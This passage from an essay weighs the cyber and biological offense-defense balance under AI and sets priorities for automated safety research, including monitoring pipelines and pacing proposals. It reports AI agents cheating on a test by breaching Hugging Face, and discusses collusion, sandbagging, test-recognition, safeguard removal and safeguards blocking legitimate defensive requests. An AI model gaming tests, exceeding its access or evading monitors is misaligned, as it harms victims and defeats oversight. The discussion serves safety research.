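A lack of data may hold attackers back too. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training the protein model AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Its training data took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Agents can make the programming cheaper, but they can't easily replace missing experiments. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful uses of biological AI, though probably not for every use. Automated labs would weaken this bottleneck for both attackers and defenders by producing data faster.

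Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and their result for software doesn't easily apply to such attacks. A software maker might eventually find nearly all the flaws in one program, but nobody can develop and test a vaccine against every possible pathogen. Clean air and masks are more like the completed wall, because they don't depend on which airborne pathogen is spreading.

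### Early attack, later defense

The cybersecurity scholar Lennart Maschmeyer also expects attackers to gain first and defenders later, but for a different reason. In *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he argues that AI is good at the fast, accurate detection defenders need but bad at the creativity and deception attackers need. He thinks attackers have an advantage now because defenders are slow to adopt AI, and that this advantage will shrink as more defenders adopt it.

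His main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a test. The agents carried out 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected them almost at once with help from its own agents. This is good evidence that fast, indiscriminate attacks are easy to notice, but weaker evidence about attackers who try to stay hidden, since they could tell their agents to work slowly. Detection also didn't stop the agents from breaching the network. AISI's hardest test doesn't settle the question either, because no security team was watching.

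So far, the evidence fits the early part of the prediction. British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in the fall of 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. A leveling-off could mean that agents were running out of flaws to find, as in the model with ten flaws. Nobody has yet observed one across software as a whole, though verified code could bring it closer.

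### Organizations that update slowly

Even if careful defenders eventually gain the advantage, many organizations may never benefit. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

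Murphy and Stone argue that many of these firms have been safe mainly because they weren't worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes 50 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and has a 5% chance of bringing in $40,000. The attacker would spend $5,000 to bring in $2,000 on average, so the firm is safe. If agents cut the cost to $100, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,900, and the firm becomes a target even though its defenses haven't changed. The attacker can also repeat the attack against thousands of similar firms.

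The attacks of late 2026 support this view, because British officials found that none of them relied on new weaknesses. Murphy and Stone expect slow firms to invest more, but probably only after attackers have done substantial damage. Some of these firms can avoid the problem by moving to services that a large technology company keeps up to date, though this is harder for a factory that runs its machines with homemade software.

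### The cost of running strong models

CNAS gives another reason to expect attackers to gain. The strongest AI can be expensive to run, and defenders have to protect everything, whereas attackers can concentrate on one weak point.

The size of this advantage depends on prices. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest test was $168. At that price, a health service with 2,000 separate hospital networks could test each of them once for $336,000, which it could probably afford. But if an attacker runs the model 100 times against one hospital, for $16,800, the health service would have to spend $33.6 million to test every network as thoroughly. Attackers benefit most when extra runs keep finding new ways in. When several hospitals use the same software, the health service can test it once and share the fix.

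Abilities slightly below the best have become much cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared older Claude models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told CyberScoop that cheaper models are crossing a threshold where they provide "net value at a cheaper price". Cheap models weaken the argument from cost by making it easier for defenders to check everything, but they also let poorer attackers take part. The argument remains strongest for the newest and most expensive models.

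CNAS also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more, because a company can't accept an agent that shuts down its own network by mistake, whereas a reckless attacker may not care about collateral damage. Maschmeyer argues the opposite, because an unreliable agent might attack the wrong target or invent the data it was supposed to steal. They seem to have different attackers in mind. A criminal who sends agents against a thousand firms can ignore 990 failures, but a spy agency that wants one particular document can't. Unreliable agents therefore probably help criminals more than states.

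### Why there may be no single answer

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 claims about its general character. He considered how AI might change each one and identified 44 likely effects, but no overall advantage for either side. He describes these judgments as preliminary.

The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to judge partly because people use "balance" to mean different things, including the money each side spends, the damage attackers do, the influence they gain by threatening to attack and the inconvenience that security causes. AI could move these in different directions. For example, a company's agents might reduce damage by stopping more intrusions, while its staff have to prove their identity ten times a day.

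The evidence so far supports Lohn's refusal to name one winner, but it allows more specific predictions. A browser maker that can find flaws and update its users within days has a good chance of gaining more than its attackers. A small manufacturer with old software will probably be less safe for years. CSET concludes that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably handles their overwhelming workload and they keep up with newly discovered flaws and methods of attack. The growing backlog of repairs suggests that many defenders aren't yet keeping up.

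### How long a head start lasts

Defenders can make up for slow repairs if they get new models first. A company that keeps a model private can let maintainers search for flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. This head start ends when an open-weight model catches up, because users can remove that model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. It can end sooner if someone steals the private model or gets around its safeguards.

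Open models trail private ones in hacking ability by roughly half a year, according to several measurements. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well as private ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had usually been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure from Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

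A large difference in scores can disappear quickly. In July, AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a private model released in June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network.

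Moonshot had tried to limit the risk by cutting hacking data before it published the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model might otherwise have been even better at hacking, but it still caught up with Mythos 5.

If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a lead of four to seven months lets defenders use models that can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. This helps only if defenders install repairs before open models catch up. A browser maker can easily do that. For the water plant in the earlier example, releasing and installing a fix alone takes 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, which fits within a seven-month lead but not a four-month one.

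A head start also helps only defenders who can use the model. Maschmeyer writes that when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyze the July break-in, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the requests, so the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead. Open models shorten the head start, but they can be the only capable tools a defender has in an emergency.

Governments already plan for short head starts. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged company boards to act within months rather than years, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

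A lead of a few months helps defenders much less in biology than in software. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, but even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Developers of vaccines and drugs would need a lead of years. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading private models on biology tasks as well as hacking. It refused none of the risky tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. For biological risks, the physical barriers to an attack therefore matter more than who gets the newest model first.

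## How to set safety research priorities

A head start of a few months is long enough to patch a browser but too short to develop a vaccine. Funders and planners of safety research therefore have to decide which work to begin years ahead and which to leave until agents can do it cheaply. Many start from the principle of differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

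### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He thought nobody could reliably prevent the development of a commercially valuable technology, because some country or laboratory would break the ban. A ban that is sometimes broken may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural world after a single release. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. Bostrom wanted defenses to be in place before many independent groups could attack. In biology, he favored work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and wanted to delay biological weapons.

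People can agree that protective work should come first and still disagree about the order in which to develop technologies. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early because it could help with other dangers. Amodei shares the principle but now wants to slow down the most capable AI.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes offer similar benefits at less risk. For research on a live virus, these might be, respectively, better containment, a vaccine, and a method that needs only harmless pieces of the virus. Funders can use substitutes to reduce a danger without banning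 anything or defending against it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress in general. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but argued that its direction matters too and that the pursuit of profit won't lead to the right one. He applied the idea to physical defense, biology, cybersecurity and protection against false information.

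Buterin (2025) also wants technology to spread power, so he favors tools that don't let a small elite decide for everyone else (*去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his follow-up essay). This goal can conflict with defense. If an AI company gives a private model only to a few trusted defenders, those defenders can repair their software sooner, but they and the company also gain power over everyone who lacks the model.

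### Two opposed rules

A funder who wants to favor defense still has to choose between defensive projects. One rule is to fund the fields that automate well, because each dollar buys more research there. In the experiment on ten alignment failures, the agents' work cost about $130 and beat ideas that had cost up to $1,200 each in researchers' time. At $1.20 per theorem, $1 million would pay for about 800,000 proofs about small programs.

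But nobody has 800,000 specifications worth proving. When proofs are this cheap, spending more on them adds little, while a person who writes a good specification can add a lot. The opposite rule is therefore to put people and money into the slow steps that AI won't soon speed up, such as laboratory work, manufacturing, specifications, tests and the distribution of fixes. In the earlier water plant example, releasing and installing a repair takes 24 weeks. Once agents can find and fix the flaw instantly, halving those 24 weeks would protect the plant twice as fast, and a better agent for finding flaws wouldn't protect it any sooner.

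Following only the second rule would also be a mistake, because money can't shorten every slow step, and a large vaccine factory is of little use without a good vaccine to make.

### Deciding what can wait

Suppose a research field will become 50 times as fast in two years. A project that takes one researcher a year today will then take about a week. If nobody needs the result before then, doing the project now saves only that week of later work. In a field that becomes 1.5 times as fast, a year's work now saves about 35 weeks. A researcher who could work equally well in either field should therefore usually choose the one that will speed up less.

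This reasoning fails if someone needs the result sooner. A company that releases a model next spring can't wait two years for a cheap way to test it.

It also fails if the work makes the automation possible. Suppose one researcher spends a year building tools that bring the 50-fold speed-up forward by six months. If ten people work in the field, those six months are worth about 250 researcher-years at today's speed (10 × 0.5 × 50).

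The speed-up is likely to arrive gradually. If the field's speed grows at a constant percentage rate from 1 to 50 times over the two years, a project that would take a year at today's speed takes less than seven months if it begins today, because the tools improve along the way. Starting it a year from now saves labor, since it then takes only about six and a half weeks, but it finishes almost seven months later than if it had begun today.

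The forecast could also be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the speed-up never comes, a researcher-year spent now saves an average of about six weeks of later work instead of one week. If the chance is 50%, it saves about six months. Past forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. In the Active Site trial, far fewer novices with AI succeeded than forecasters expected, while AISI concluded within three months that hacking ability was growing much faster than it had estimated.

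Planners can count back from the date when people will need a result. Suppose a mask factory takes three years to build today and will take two with AI's help. If people need the masks in four years, construction has to start within two years. If AI makes proof research 50 times faster, a five-year proof project will take about five weeks, so it can start in the last few months before people need the result.

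The two rules conflict much less if funders allocate people's time separately from money for computing. Money for agents and chips can go to the fast fields once the agents work well, for as long as people can use the results. Most of people's time should go to the slow steps. In the fast fields, people should concentrate on urgent results and on whatever agents need before they can take over. This suggests roughly the following division for the five fields.

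| Field | Work for people to start now | Work that can often wait for better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Useful definitions and statements about AI systems or encryption | Proofs of well-defined statements that nobody needs yet |
| Formal verification | Specifications for widely used software and plans for getting verified code adopted | Long proofs about software that isn't urgent to protect |
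| Interpretability | Standards for a good explanation and test models with known hidden behaviors | Small variations on existing tools |
| Cybersecurity | Repair capacity, faster installation and replacement of old equipment | Searches that would only add low-priority reports to a backlog |
| Wet-lab biosecurity | Laboratory capacity, prototype vaccines, factories, masks and air filters | Designs for molecules that no laboratory has time to test |

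### Early access and reserved computing power

AI companies can give safety researchers an advantage by letting them use new models first. Wehner, who forecast that most capabilities research would speed up before most safety research, suggests that a company could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that people who work on cyber and biological defense should get similar priority, including trusted partners outside the company.

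Wehner would also like companies to commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. We can roughly estimate the effect with Tadepalli's formula for AI research, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45. If a company raised safety's share of its research compute from 2% to 12% without moving any staff, safety research would go about 2.2 times as fast (6^0.45), while capabilities research would slow down by about 5%. The gain is large because safety starts with so little compute. It would be smaller if safety researchers had few experiments worth running, but they could also use the chips to run agents, which would add labor as well as compute.

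Researchers need to secure these commitments early. Hobbhahn expects that some safety methods will require large training runs just when everyone in the company wants the same chips. The company's leaders have to decide whose work comes first, so an agent can't resolve the conflict by working faster.

### Research pipelines built in advance

Early access achieves little if researchers spend the first month working out how to use the model. Hobbhahn proposes building pipelines, which are fixed research procedures that a new model can run as soon as it arrives. Some coding tools already work this way and improve on the day a company releases a better model. He thinks agents can automate many such procedures well before they can come up with good research ideas.

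One of his examples is a pipeline for using a new model while another model that researchers trust monitors it:

1. Before the new model arrives, researchers prepare tests for whether it is misaligned, whether it would collude with another model, and whether it deliberately does badly on tests. They also prepare the safety tasks that it will carry out.
2. When the model arrives, they first check that it isn't hiding its abilities.
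3. They establish that they can trust it as a monitor, or that a smaller model they already trust can monitor it.
4. They run the tests for serious misalignment.
5. They give the model the prepared tasks, such as attacking AI systems to find weaknesses or building better tests.

A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, so Hobbhahn wants researchers to develop ways to detect and reduce this recognition before they rely on the other results.

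He expects AI systems as good as the best human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. By the simple timing argument, people should leave the preparation to those systems, but the pipelines meet both exceptions because they let each model start improving the safety of the next one immediately. A reader of the essay who is building such tools estimates that the full setup could take more than two years, which is another reason not to wait.

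Hobbhahn also describes a way to fund this work without relying on a forecast. A new organization would receive $2.5 million, of which $1 million would pay for staff and $1.1 million for computing during development. The remaining $400,000 would pay for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, from about $6,300 to $200,000. If safety improved predictably with each doubling, the funder would pay for larger runs. If it didn't, the funder could close the organization or try again with a similar budget.

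*AI tools for existential security* (Forethought, March 2025) proposes more broadly speeding up the development and adoption of AI tools that help people forecast, negotiate and deal with specific dangers, for example by preparing data for these tools and helping institutions adopt them. It points out that even a small speed-up could matter if a protective tool then arrives just before a danger instead of just after it.

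#### When safety tools help capabilities too

The main objection to building these tools is that they may advance capabilities. Software that lets agents run hundreds of interpretability experiments can also let them run experiments to make models smarter. Wehner considers this a significant risk but expects safety research to gain more. If a tool makes safety research 50% faster and capabilities research 5% faster, safety gains 43% relative to capabilities (1.5 ÷ 1.05). If it makes both 50% faster, their relative speed stays the same, but dangerous systems arrive sooner. Governments and factories, which can't speed up as much, then have less time to prepare.

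A reader of Hobbhahn's essay worries that if agents automate the experimental side of alignment research but not the theory, AI may start improving itself before anyone has methods that would still work on a superintelligence. The reader thinks automated interpretability is useful but especially likely to cause this. This worry is a good reason to fund theorists alongside automated pipelines, but a weaker reason to avoid the pipelines, because companies will automate capabilities research anyway.

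### Better tests

Wehner's forecast depends heavily on the clearer feedback that capabilities researchers get. If better tests raised the feedback score of every safety area by three points out of ten, the overall lead of capabilities research would fall from 1.24 points to about 0.4. He recommends building such tests by training models to misbehave in known ways and by simulating contests between an attacking model and the safeguards meant to stop it. He also wants safety researchers to publish their failed experiments and working notes so that agents could learn from them.

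More tests could also draw attention away from problems that nobody can measure. If agents can raise a sycophancy score overnight, a funder sees quick progress and may pay for more of the same work, while a failure that has no benchmark may go unstudied. A score can also rise without any improvement in safety, and the undetected errors discussed earlier can occur even when nobody is trying to cheat.

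Hobbhahn expects agents to produce thousands of proposals, and researchers to have to choose among them with little time to understand each one, so he wants many different measures that are hard to game. A reader suggests treating a test like published software. Its developers would number each version so that nobody compares scores from different versions, and would keep part of the test private. They would also have people check 1% or 2% of the cases, and pay anyone who shows how to raise the score without improving safety. These precautions protect existing tests but don't help with problems that have no test. Funders could set aside a fixed part of their budget for those problems, so that they don't spend it all where results are easier to get.

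### When safety work must keep pace

Researchers call the extra investment needed to keep a technology safe a safety tax. For most technologies, this tax doesn't depend much on what the technology can do. Better solar panels, for instance, don't help engineers do research on solar panels. But AI can do both the research that makes it more capable and the research that makes it safer, so its safety tax depends on which of the two it automates first.

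Suppose a company stays safe as long as it makes one unit of safety progress for every four units of capabilities progress. Without automation, it has to spend 20% of its research budget on safety. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, the necessary share rises to 56%. If the speed-ups are reversed, it falls to about 5%.

The tax is probably low for the first systems about as smart as people, because they would find it hard to build an independent power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. It may be low again for very advanced superintelligence, since researchers would by then have learned a lot about building safe systems. The most dangerous period would therefore be when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent.

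Uneven automation is a bigger problem in the middle period than before or after it. While people still do much of the research, no field can get very far ahead of the others. Very advanced AI could eventually automate every field, and the speed of each would then depend mainly on how much computing power people gave it. In between, AI might be superhuman at capabilities research but much less useful for safety research, where success is harder to measure. Automation is well under way at AI companies. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though more code doesn't mean eight times as much progress.

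The tax may never come down. AI does best where answers are clearly right or wrong, so even a superintelligence might be bad at the philosophical judgments that some safety questions require. Still, the argument is useful for deciding what to do first. Safety work on the first human-level systems can't wait, because nobody can do it afterwards. Governments and companies also need to prepare agreements that would let them spend far more on safety during the dangerous period, when each will be tempted to spend less than its competitors.

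#### Racing first and catching up later

An AI company could apply the timing argument to itself by racing ahead of less careful competitors, pausing shortly before its AI became dangerous, and using its lead for safety work that had become very fast. The writer Scott Alexander has defended keeping this option open. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this plan rests on the same reasoning as cruder calls to win the race, that "we" are the good side and must therefore build the dangerous technology first. Other companies may be just as convinced of their own good intentions, and if they all act on that belief, none will have much of a lead.

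Even a successful race would help some fields far more than others. Measured at today's speed, a field working 50 times faster would make 25 years of progress in a six-month pause, while one working 1.5 times faster would make nine months. The company might have excellent proofs and interpretability tools while the world still had too few vaccines and many old computers.

### Waiting before a model builds the next

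Slowing capabilities research is another way to help safety research keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower capabilities progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing harm would have time to catch up.

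On November 30, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The law would also pace frontier development and limit how fast AI can improve AI. That limit depends on a waiting period, described in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

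If every new model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The delay would usually be shorter than the wait, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the company would do in 90 days with the old model what it could have done in 60 with the new one, so it would lose 30 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the company would lose 81 days. The rule would therefore have little effect on gradual progress and a large effect on sudden jumps.

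The company could use the new model for safety research during the wait, much as in Wehner's proposal for a month of early access. But someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. For example, a method for training models with less compute could free chips for safety tests and also make the next model more capable.

#### Objections from both sides

Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards.

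Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. He assumes that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that nobody can stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, that AI would arrive only 84 days later. The delay would be only 28 days if the company kept working with the previous model during each wait and each new model were 1.5 times as fast. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström wants companies to stop, whatever their competitors do. Amodei replies to such demands that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely.

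David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that the plan would entrench large companies. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argues that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses with many small custom models can't. A law that covered only the most capable models could address much of this objection, but it would leave out smaller models that people can download and modify, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous.

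Others doubt that any slowdown will happen. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one, but he was responding to an earlier call by Anthropic, not the November plan. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by October. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals. The leaders of competing laboratories have also called for limits, but VandeHei and Allen note that there were still no new laws almost three months after Amodei's first essay.

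OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei. VandeHei and Allen report that the leaders want shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, and want each company to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. A fixed wait is easier to enforce because anyone with access to the records can count the days, but it ends on schedule even if the safety research has failed. A threshold could hold a company back for as long as the research takes, but someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which can take outside reviewers months.

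A more drastic option is to limit hardware. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that Buterin proposed a worldwide mechanism that could cut available computing power by 90% to 99%. Such a cut would also take chips away from the agents that do safety research, and so would favor work that needs few chips, such as building factories, installing repairs and writing specifications.
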